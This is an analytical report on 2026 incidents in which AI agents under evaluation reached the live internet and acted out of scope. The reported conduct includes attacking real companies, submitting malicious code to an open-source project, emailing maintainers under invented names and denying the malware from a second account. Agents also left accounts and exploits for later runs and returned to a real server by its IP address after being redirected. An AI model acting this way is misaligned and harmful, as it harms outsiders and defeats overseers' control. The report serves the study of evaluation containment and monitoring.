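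Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during a test was a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, head of Gray Swan, which also tests leading models before release, was more forgiving, suggesting that an evaluator could follow every existing best practice and still need new ones. That may be true of the Hugging Face incident, where the models used a previously unknown flaw to get past a barrier. Mittelsteadt's criticism fits Irregular's case better, because the internet connection was already open. Irregular itself says better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind, though it doubts this will remain true as models improve.

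Irregular's spokesperson also played down what the models had done, saying that the incidents did not involve a sandbox escape or "a sophisticated cyber action". The Record found this hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of the "extensive lengths" to which Mythos 5 had gone. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a model can use simple methods with great persistence. The distinction probably mattered little to the companies whose systems the models entered. The Record also asked Irregular and the three developers known at the time whether law enforcement had contacted them about possible computer misuse offences, and none answered.

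In its post-mortem, Irregular promised several improvements, including more manual review of the models' behaviour and an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. But CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* noted that Irregular gave few details of how it had fixed the original problems. Without those details, another evaluator can't tell whether its own environments have the same problems.

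Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave more detail at a Bloomberg conference in London on 3 November. He said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular had corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). This supports the misconfiguration account over the anonymous source's version. The same-day fix also suggests that the fault was simple, which makes it harder to explain why Irregular's tests could reach the internet in January and still could in the spring.

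## July and October 2026: incidents at the UK AI Security Institute and Trajectory Labs

Irregular's customers had expected their tests to be offline, but AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. In late July 2026, the agents used it to attack real people and organisations.

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times on the two ranges, asking each agent to find a flag in a simulated network. AISI later counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had also published the malicious package in one of Irregular's tests, took 17 of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in one of its 35 runs. The other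 five models stayed within scope in all 44 of their runs.

About one run in twelve therefore went wrong, compared with Irregular's figure of fewer than one in 10,000. The rates are not directly comparable, because AISI's agents all had internet access and a very hard task. Spot checks would probably have missed Irregular's incidents, but someone who read 20 of AISI's 122 transcripts at random would have had about an 85 percent chance of picking at least one of the ten that went wrong.

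### What the agents did

Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. According to Willison (2026), who quotes AISI's technical report, the agent searched the code-sharing site GitHub for words connected with its task. It found a real open-source project, apparently mistook it for part of the exercise, and proposed a change that contained malicious code. It then emailed both maintainers under invented names. When someone warned publicly that the change was malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong.

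Agents also sent people files that would run malicious code and planted hidden instructions where they expected other AI systems to read them. AISI says it had never before seen a model try to manipulate real people to get past security, a tactic known as social engineering.

One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used the accounts. This is also a problem for the measurement, because evaluators who repeat a task usually assume that each run starts afresh. OpenAI had a similar problem in the test that reached Hugging Face. Its researchers said in August that their agents had shared exploits and passwords for weeks through an internal software server, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. OpenAI rebuilt the server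 and deleted the messages, but the agents found another way to share them.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, largely because of people outside the institute, whose caution an evaluator can hardly count as part of its containment. A maintainer refused the malicious change. SC Media reports that an outsider, Sinan Can Demir, had warned the maintainer about it, and that the agent used its second account to discredit Demir. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, to which the agent briefly had access. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance.

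### From the first action to containment

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious change on GitHub. AISI declared a security incident, and within an hour of the alert it ended all runs and isolated the machines involved. Later that day it cut off all users' access to the models it had been testing and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

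The response took an hour, but detecting the incident took between two and three and a half days. That is still much faster than in the Irregular cases, where some intrusions went unnoticed for months, but it depended on luck. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, and this unusual traffic set off the first alert. An agent that sent its emails and files over ordinary connections might have continued until the end of its run. The main run covered about 34.5 hours, and Demir may well have recognised the malware before AISI knew anything was wrong.

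Over the following days, AISI checked all 122 runs using automated scans of the transcripts and expert reading. It told GitHub about the incident, worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind, and helped notify the users the agents had contacted. It also got in touch with other affected parties. On 4 August, a week after the alert, it published a summary and a technical report, and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

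### A connection that worked as intended

Testing the network before the first run could have exposed Irregular's fault, but at AISI the same test would have given the expected result, because internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time.

AISI gives two reasons for allowing internet access. A capable human attacker would have it, so a test without it might underestimate the model, and the agents needed to download tools. The second reason justifies less access than the first, because a short list of approved sites would probably have been enough for downloads. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations outside the cyber ranges. Such a list would have blocked Tor and the file-transfer service, but it might have included GitHub, where a lot of hacking software is available. In that case, AISI would have had to let the agents download code from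 GitHub while preventing them from creating accounts or posting.

Willison was surprised that AISI ran these agents "without any form of network sandboxing at all". AISI did isolate them in virtual machines, and none tried to break out. The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's own systems but did little to protect anyone else.

The instructions did not limit what the agents could do online either. AISI says it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told not to manipulate people. This explanation is only partly convincing, because CAISI had recommended before July that evaluators write down every rule they intend to enforce.

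A clearer prompt might not have been enough, however. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, put the model into simulated copies of the original test. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. An evaluator should still state the limits, since this takes almost no effort, but these results are a good reason not to rely on the model to respect them. Such reasoning also makes monitoring harder, because a reviewer who reads that the target is fictional may believe it, especially in a test full of fictional companies.

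Some of the task prompts were also wrong. In several runs, the error led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. This fits what happened at Irregular, where agents that could not reach their target looked for another. But in other AISI runs, agents that had the information they needed still acted out of scope.

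AISI had considered the risk of internet access for earlier models and judged it acceptable. It says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action by AISI's agents. Anyone reconsidering the decision that week would have had a strong reason to pause the runs, although four days was little time to redesign the tests and OpenAI's models had broken through a barrier that AISI's agents never faced.

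Finally, nobody was monitoring the evaluation itself, and the alert came from general security monitoring of AISI's systems. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents involved different failures but shared a lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

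Martin is right that monitoring would have helped in all these cases. A simple alarm for outgoing traffic would have suited Irregular's tests, but it would not have been enough at AISI, where a monitor would have had to distinguish between an agent downloading a tool from GitHub and one submitting malware to it.

### Faults in the plan and departures from it

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that treating the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents as one kind of failure would lead to the wrong remedies. For quality assurance, the most useful distinction is between incidents where people departed from a plan and incidents where they followed a bad one.

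Most of what went wrong at AISI was not a deviation from the plan, as laboratories and clinical trials use the term. The open connection and the disabled filters were deliberate. The missing limits in the prompt and the reliance on general monitoring also seem to have been part of the design, or at least nobody had planned anything else. The faulty task prompts were a deviation, assuming that AISI meant every agent to have a task it could solve by the intended route. An inspector who compared the set-up with the plan before the first run could have caught those prompts but would have passed everything else.

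A deviation log for these 122 runs might therefore have looked excellent, with a single entry for the prompts. Correcting the prompts would have helped in some runs, but not in those where the agents misbehaved despite having the right instructions.

The agents' own actions are harder to classify. They went beyond the scope AISI intended, but AISI had not stated that limit in the prompt. A reviewer could recognise an attack on a volunteer programmer as out of scope without a written rule. Reviewers might reasonably disagree about milder actions, such as creating an account on a public website, so the count of 19 could depend on the reviewer.

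Catching a faulty plan requires a separate review before the test starts, by someone with the authority to reject the plan. In a drug trial, an ethics committee does this by considering how the protocol could affect participants. A laboratory's quality assurance unit does not have that role. A reviewer of AISI's test would have had to ask what a capable model could do to outsiders through an open connection, and whether the evaluation needed that connection.

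One approval is also not enough when the models being tested keep changing. AISI's judgement about internet access may have been sound at first, but it became unsound when AISI gave the same connection to a much more capable model. A written plan could have recorded which models the judgement covered, so that testing a new one would require somebody to make the decision again. Checking runs for departures from the plan can't replace this, because a run that follows an outdated plan exactly will pass.

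Outsiders can also find it hard to tell the two kinds of fault apart. One anonymous source suggested that Irregular's engineers wanted their machines online. If so, they were following their own plan but departing from their customers' plan. AISI's incident is easier to classify because AISI designed the test, ran it, and said openly that the connection was intentional.

AISI concluded that it and other evaluators should justify internet access each time they grant it, monitor evaluations while they run, and design them on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its remit. It also promised more checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable. In October, AISI (2026) stated the underlying principle more strongly, writing that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

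### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

That same month, agents in another outside evaluation repeatedly targeted a real website belonging to Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data and benchmarks on AI. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events involving the evaluation company Trajectory Labs, in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff but did not access any private data. The evaluation concerned alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) rather than hacking ability, but the containment problem was much the same.

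Neely (2026) reports in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that Trajectory gave the agents an impossible task and told them never to stop or give up. The agents searched Epoch's live website for benchmark answers that did not exist there. They looked for hidden parts of the site, tried to inject commands into its database, and posed as Epoch employees, using real names and job titles. Trajectory then redirected them to a local copy of the site. Twice, the agents worked out that they were on a copy, found the real server's IP address, and went back to it.

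Neely mentions a planted honeypot, a decoy used to attract and detect intruders. It may be how the agents' visits were discovered, but he does not say who set it up or who reported the visits. Trajectory and Epoch both published their accounts on 13 November, about two to six weeks after the events, though no regulator had required them to. In its account, Trajectory acknowledged that there was a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

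AISI had published its lessons more than two months earlier, and Trajectory's test followed them only in part. The advice to make sure a task is solvable did not really apply, because Trajectory presumably made the task impossible on purpose, to see what the agents would do under pressure. But a company that deliberately creates this pressure has more reason to expect agents to exceed their remit, and these agents could still reach the live site.

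The local copy was sensible because it gave the agents something realistic to explore without involving Epoch's server. But the redirect apparently caught only requests for the site by name, not requests to its numerical address. If Trajectory had blocked all outside addresses except the ones it needed, knowing the numerical address would not have helped the agents. The second return is harder to excuse than the first, because an engineer could have tested the repair by trying the numerical address from inside the test environment before letting any agent continue.

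The manager's medical leave was an ordinary problem, and the OECD already advises laboratories on what to do when a study director is absent. If Trajectory's plan required the manager's oversight and nobody took over, Trajectory departed from its plan. If the plan made no provision for absence, the plan was faulty. Naming a deputy would have been a simple precaution in either case.

Neely argues that both organisations were disciplined by the certainty that the other would publish. This argument has some merit, but it holds only if the affected party knows what happened. Most of the organisations in Anthropic's July report had noticed nothing, so they could not have published anything.

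Epoch proposed three minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it, and full reporting afterwards. Consent would have been practical in Epoch's case if Trajectory could foresee that its agents would look for answers on the site. AISI could not have asked the maintainers on GitHub for consent beforehand, because the agent chose their project during the run.

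## July to December 2026: searching the records for missed faults

A security alert exposed the problem at AISI within days, but Anthropic had no such alert, so it had to search old transcripts for intrusions that nobody had noticed.

### Anthropic's two searches

The first search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, and there were too many transcripts for people to read, so it used an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where and how to look. The search found three of the four incidents.

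In August, staff were gathering transcripts for METR, the non-profit evaluator that was going to investigate the incidents. They found a set that the first search had missed, although those runs had also had internet access. Anthropic scanned the set and found the fourth incident, from January. Preparing for an outside investigation was therefore useful in itself, because it required working out which transcripts existed.

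The first search did not cover every transcript. Anthropic had to judge which runs could have reached the internet, and it had already been wrong about that once, when it believed the machines were offline. A laboratory under GLP has a master schedule of all its studies and could check the coverage of a search against it.

For the second search, Anthropic collected about 481 million transcripts, over 3,000 times as many as before. The sources included its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments, and the logs of subagents (helpers that a model starts to do part of its work). The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe or worse.

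This is much better evidence than the first search provided, but it doesn't prove that there were only four incidents. The search may have missed milder ones, which an evaluator would also want to know about. For example, if a model tries and fails to get into a stranger's server, the attempt still shows that the connection is open.

Finding the four incidents again is also a fairly weak test of the search. A search that caught only half of all incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of catching all four. Anthropic knew about these four beforehand, so it could have designed the search around them. A better test would be to plant transcripts with known faults without telling the people who run the search. If they found every one of 59 varied cases, Anthropic could be 95 percent confident that the search catches at least 95 percent of faults like those.

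Anthropic had already found all four incidents before the larger search, which mainly provided evidence that there were no more of that severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* wrongly describes the larger search as necessary for finding them, but it is right that almost no other developer could search on this scale. It also points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. Searching is expensive, and a company that never searches has nothing to report.

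### Reading a sample

A smaller evaluator may only be able to have people read some of its transcripts. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 run in 10,000, the upper limit of the rate Irregular reported for its incidents. Someone who reads 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999^1,000).

A reader needs about 30,000 transcripts for a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one of every 10,000. The number needed is approximately three divided by the rate of the fault. At an hour each, reading 30,000 transcripts would take more than 15 years of full-time work, and an hour isn't long for some of these runs, in which the model took about 2,000 actions.

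Finding no faults in a sample can still leave many undetected. Someone could check the first stage of Anthropic's larger search by reading some of the 472 million transcripts it did not flag. If they read 3,000 and found no faults, then by the same approximation the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or about 472,000 faulty transcripts.

An evaluator might instead read a fixed share of the runs, say 10 percent. That sample has only a 10 percent chance of including an incident confined to one run, as three of Anthropic's four were, however many runs there are. Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, and a 10 percent sample would have had about a 34 percent chance of including at least one of those.

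The sample would have had about a 52 percent chance of including at least one of the seven runs involved in the four incidents. Finding one would probably have prompted a full search, so even this modest sample would have had some value. But the evaluator would still have had about a 48 percent chance of finding none of them, and only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of seeing all four incidents.

These figures assume that readers recognise every fault they see. If they notice only four out of five, they need to read 37,500 transcripts instead of 30,000. They also have to read each transcript to the end. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic examined most closely, the model took just over 2,000 actions. It spent about 1,800 of them on its permitted target before it found the real company, so a reader who stopped 85 percent of the way through would have seen nothing wrong.

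An open connection usually affects every run with the same network settings, even if the model attacks an outsider in only one of them. Evaluators are therefore more likely to find the fault if they read a few transcripts from every environment and look for any reply from an outside address than if they choose transcripts at random. It also makes sense to start with long runs and those where the target stopped responding.

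### Alarms in a hacking test

Software can check every transcript, but ordinary security alarms flag nearly everything a model does when its task is to attack, as Irregular had pointed out. Anthropic saw this when it ran its cyber classifiers, the filters on its public models, on transcripts from the first three incidents. The classifiers all went off within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise.

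Anthropic then scored only the models' actions. Each classifier still flagged more than 40 percent of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. The classifiers would have stopped the permitted part of the test as well as the intrusions, so Anthropic does not use them in hacking evaluations.

An alarm for outside addresses avoids this problem in an offline test, but it is less precise on old transcripts. The first stage of the larger search looked for such addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, presumably because web addresses also appear in a lot of harmless text. If the second stage had wrongly flagged one in a thousand of those, people would have had 9,200 false alarms to read. Some of the monitors that Anthropic later tested on the transcripts missed an incident.

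### What a transcript can reveal

Once reviewers find the right transcript, they can learn a lot about causes from it. Anthropic learned that its internal research model had lost its target because the target machine was set to shut down after 24 hours, which was too short for the longest runs.

The early version of Opus 4.6 had cut off its target by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's. The model recognised this and tried to abort the task, but the command failed because Anthropic's test software was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times. Checking Irregular's network could not have revealed this second fault.

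Anthropic also used the transcripts to test a remedy. It replayed the research model's run with new instructions that let the model end a broken task without penalty. The model then always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. An evaluator can provide a working stop command with little effort, and should test it before the first run.

A transcript contains only what the model wrote and received. It can show that an outside server stopped responding, but often not why, and it can't show everything the server's owner lost. Network logs provide some of the missing information because they can record connections that don't appear in the transcript.

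US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked Anthropic in August whether anyone had collected such logs, who was responsible for reviewing them, and whether anyone had noticed unusual traffic before 23 July. In a second letter, on 2 September, he complained that Anthropic had not addressed these questions in its reply. He also said it had not fully answered which dates, models and kinds of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones.

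A week later Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident. Its report dates the discovery only to August, so it is unclear whether the company already knew about the incident when it replied to Casar on 24 August. Casar was right to ask about coverage, because readers can't judge what a search of 141,006 runs might have missed without knowing what it left out.

### How the diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). It thought the models had arguably made a reasonable mistake in taking real systems for simulated ones. It was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own after it identified its target as real.

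By 9 September Anthropic still believed that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it now also blamed two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm.

The July diagnosis relied heavily on what the models had written in their reasoning. For the September report, Anthropic also ran experiments. In one, it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received during its run, one at a time. The copies judged that 79 percent of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified evidence of a real system in only about 1 percent of its actions. It was evidently able to recognise a real system, but mostly failed to do so during the task.

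Another experiment restarted the run just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious package, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from 11 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45 percent. This is strong evidence against the July explanation, because a mistaken belief can't be the main cause if correcting it hardly changes what the model does.

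When told bluntly that the server was on the public internet, the model no longer uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22 percent of replays it still looked for a simulated way to upload it.

The research model's decision to stop was partly luck. Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the real company, for up to ten actions each time, and the model backed off in only 5.5 percent of replays. In July, Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better to such signs, but it based this on one run of the research model, and another run could easily have given the opposite impression.

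The experiments also raise doubts about how much a written scope can help. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted targets immediately before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped 90 percent of the time, compared with only 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier. A rule at the start of a run with almost 1,900 actions might have little effect by the end. It might still keep the model from starting on a harmful plan, but these replays did not test that because the model was already well into its run.

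Some corrections made the incidents look less serious. Anthropic reported in July that 15 real systems had run the malicious package, but it now believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that were deliberately examining new packages. A day after publishing the September report, it corrected a statement that the research model had got into several neighbouring systems. The model had tried to enter several but got into only one.

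The revised diagnosis has weaknesses too. Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to classify the results and could not check all their judgements by hand. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute percentages. Its attempts to read the models' internal states gave only weak evidence about whether those states represented doubt that was missing from the models' written output.

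A first report should therefore separate what happened from why it happened. The findings about the open connection and the false statement in the prompt have not changed since July, but the number of incidents and the main explanation have. Anthropic now says it should not have used Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

Anthropic was still right to publish quickly. The July report appeared six days after Anthropic found the incidents, and Anthropic's earlier warning to Irregular helped three other developers learn of intrusions by their own models. Waiting until September for a better explanation would have delayed the public warning by six weeks. A quick report can avoid most of the problems of early publication by listing the records searched and labelling the cause as provisional.

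### METR's investigation

Anthropic was discussing an outside review with METR in July, and by 9 September the two had signed an agreement for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR may speak to Anthropic's employees, who are allowed to share confidential information with it. It also has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, without which it would have little chance of finding others. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

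According to The Decoder, METR had wanted investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion to be able to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, see complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff. METR estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but thought a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

METR's work at OpenAI was of the narrower kind. According to its report, reposted by beSpacific (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI, looking mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July. Earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation process were out of scope. METR could therefore examine how the agents had behaved that week, but it was not checking whether OpenAI had found everything.

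In October Anthropic gave METR broader access for assessing its models and safety practices. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), describes the access as similar to an employee's. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), adds that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

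These terms are better than those for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR. The reviewers worked only from the report's internal version, and Anthropic had the right to block publication, though it removed nothing.

Even without a veto, a company can withhold a lot of evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A report on the hacking incidents should need fewer removals,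 because a faulty network setting is unlikely to be a trade secret, but it might have to protect the companies that the models attacked.

Eight weeks from 9 September would have ended in early November. In late November, METR's *Updates* page still listed no report on the Anthropic incidents. This is only weak evidence that METR had not published one, because the page also omits its August report on OpenAI. If METR had not published a report, Anthropic was still the only source for the count of four incidents and the explanation for them.

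## August to December 2026: new requirements for evaluators

Anthropic changed its rules for outside evaluators before it had finished diagnosing the incidents. After the July disclosures, it had paused external hacking tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, lists the conditions for resuming them. British, American and Australian government agencies announced their own measures in October and November.

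### Anthropic's conditions for partners

Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it usually only ran automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The practices apply in full to evaluators that run hacking tests with their own sandboxes, scaffolds or agents, and Anthropic says it follows them too.

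By default, a test must run in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The only outside connection is to the model's API, through which the scaffold sends text to the model and receives its replies. The API keys stay outside the sandbox, presumably so that a model can't use them to start unsupervised copies of itself. The evaluator must verify this configuration before every evaluation, a check that would have exposed Irregular's open connection. But one evaluation can involve thousands of runs over several days, so a check at the start won't catch a network rule that an engineer changes on the second day.

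The evaluator should also have the model attack the sandbox. The model first looks for weaknesses in the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People have to supervise this closely, with the internet off and ideally with the sandbox inside a second one. Anthropic wants evaluators to do this at length before they begin, which makes sense because a model that fails to escape in 300 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 1 percent. That rate would be high for an evaluator planning thousands of runs, although in most of them the model would not be trying to escape.

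Evaluators must confirm that the task is solvable in principle, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways to do it. This is easy for a capture-the-flag task with a planted weakness. It is much harder for a range like Zero Energy, where AISI planted no route, because the only real proof that a route exists is finding one. An evaluator could at least check that every target responds and will stay up longer than the longest run.

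Every prompt should state which targets, actions and parts of the network are in scope. Anthropic wants evaluators to phrase these limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If a claim turns out to be false, as it did in Irregular's environments, the model has a reason to think that real servers are simulated. An instruction still applies if somebody has left the connection open.

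Finally, a monitor has to follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the run. The evaluator gives the monitor the scope of the exercise, and if the model goes outside it, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person. This partly answers Irregular's complaint that security software flags nearly everything in a hacking test, because the monitor looks for attacks on the wrong target instead of attacks in general. The monitor may still react one step too late. For its own evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, but it does not explicitly ask its partners to do the same.

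During the pause, Anthropic also scanned transcripts of its own recent evaluations. In those that used its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources, but it did find various misconfigurations that models had used. None led to a compromise outside the sandbox, though they suggest that even a developer with a large security team makes this kind of mistake more than once.

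### Measures by governments

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the July incident and resumed most of its evaluations around 1 October. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes AISI had promised to make before resuming. AISI tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of its tasks and environments. It also worked on how it makes decisions about risk, which matters because its staff had followed an outdated judgement about internet access. AISI calls this the first phase of the work.

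These changes bind only AISI. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, but does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

The American guidance is more detailed. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The NSA is the US government's signals intelligence agency, and CISA is its civilian cybersecurity agency. The text uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

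The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise limits the operator set explicitly or implicitly. Including implicit limits settles one of the summer's arguments, because the attack by AISI's agents on the open-source project would count as an incident even though AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone. An incident does not have to affect anyone outside the organisation.

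A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An open port that no model tries to use would probably qualify. Mistakenly restarting a run with double the token budget would not, because it affects the score rather than control of the agent. An evaluator could therefore follow the American definitions carefully and still publish unreliable results.

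The technical advice overlaps with Anthropic's. Evaluators should give agents only the access they need, state the scope, be able to stop an agent quickly, and expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The advice adds that evaluators should use fresh infrastructure for each run where possible and restrict communication between agents. These measures would have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to leave messages on an internal server, but they could not have removed the messages that AISI's agents posted on GitHub.

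*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls this the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes. It also reports that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Nobody has published evidence for such numbers, and Anthropic's larger search found no more severe incidents. But a company that hasn't defined a near-miss probably hasn't counted milder cases.

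In August the White House had also finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking ability of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Outsiders can't easily tell whether the framework has rules on containment. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

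The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, published its guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), on 12 November. The guidance covers tests in which a model can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests with reduced safeguards. It is mainly for the senior managers who authorise such tests. The agency wants them to have someone work out in advance how an agent could misuse its permissions. It recommends short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke, and it warns against relying only on prompts or on the model's own safeguards.

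The agency also wants organisations to test their emergency shutdown. This is useful because a stop command may fail when it is needed, as one did in Anthropic's January incident.

The European Union's Code of Practice predates the incidents and addresses developers, so an outside evaluator would feel it mainly through its customers.

### Who checks, who stops a run and who hears about it

The table compares Anthropic's conditions with the American practices.

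| | Anthropic | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the environment first | The evaluator, before every evaluation | The organisation running the test, using people and AI systems |
| Who may stop a run | A monitor, which also alerts a person | Automatic controls under a written policy |
| What to record | No requirement | Evidence about incidents |
| Whom to tell | A person at the evaluator | Affected parties, the government and the public |
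| Who audits compliance | Nobody named | Independent outside auditors |

In both cases the organisation running the test does the first check, so a misunderstanding with the developer about how the environment should be set up could still go unnoticed. Anthropic's default of no internet access at least makes a misunderstanding on that point less likely.

Anthropic lets evaluators rely on an AI model as the monitor, whereas the American agencies caution against depending only on AI systems. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on AI to monitor their models during tests because there is too much data for people to read. Both positions are reasonable, but an AI monitor may accept the same bad argument that convinced the agent its target was fictional. A fixed rule, such as blocking every unapproved address, avoids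 this risk because it involves no reasoning.

The American agencies want executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after being informed of the risks. That suits a decision to resume testing after an incident, but it would be too slow for a run that starts attacking outsiders at night. Somebody on duty therefore needs the authority to stop a run without asking. Anthropic's monitor can end a run automatically, but the company does not require evaluators to have anyone awake to receive the alert.

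Anthropic's conditions have no rule on records, which is their main gap. An evaluator could find an open port, close it and carry on without recording it, and Anthropic would not learn that the port had been open during last month's runs. The conditions also do not require evaluators to warn an organisation when a model has attacked it, although their contracts with Anthropic may cover this. The American practices address both gaps. They also give outsiders a way to report problems, which would help people like the programmer who spotted the malicious change on GitHub.

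Neither text creates a regulator or a penalty. The American practices are voluntary, and Anthropic asks its partners for a commitment but does not describe how it will check compliance. A developer can impose a strong sanction by withholding the model, but it can also use that power to exclude an evaluator whose findings it dislikes.

Soon after AISI's own incident, Anthropic did not let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Neither side has explained why, and the decision may have been unrelated to containment. Only selected American organisations could use the model at the time, though AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5 under a similar restriction. A published standard and an outside auditor would make it easier to judge whether such decisions are made for safety or for convenience.

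The choice of auditor is also in dispute. According to Johnson, critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't hire established security firms. This criticism is reasonable for the faults in the Irregular cases, since finding an open network connection is routine work for a security firm. Such a firm would probably be less good at working out why a model kept attacking after it had recognised that its target was a real company.

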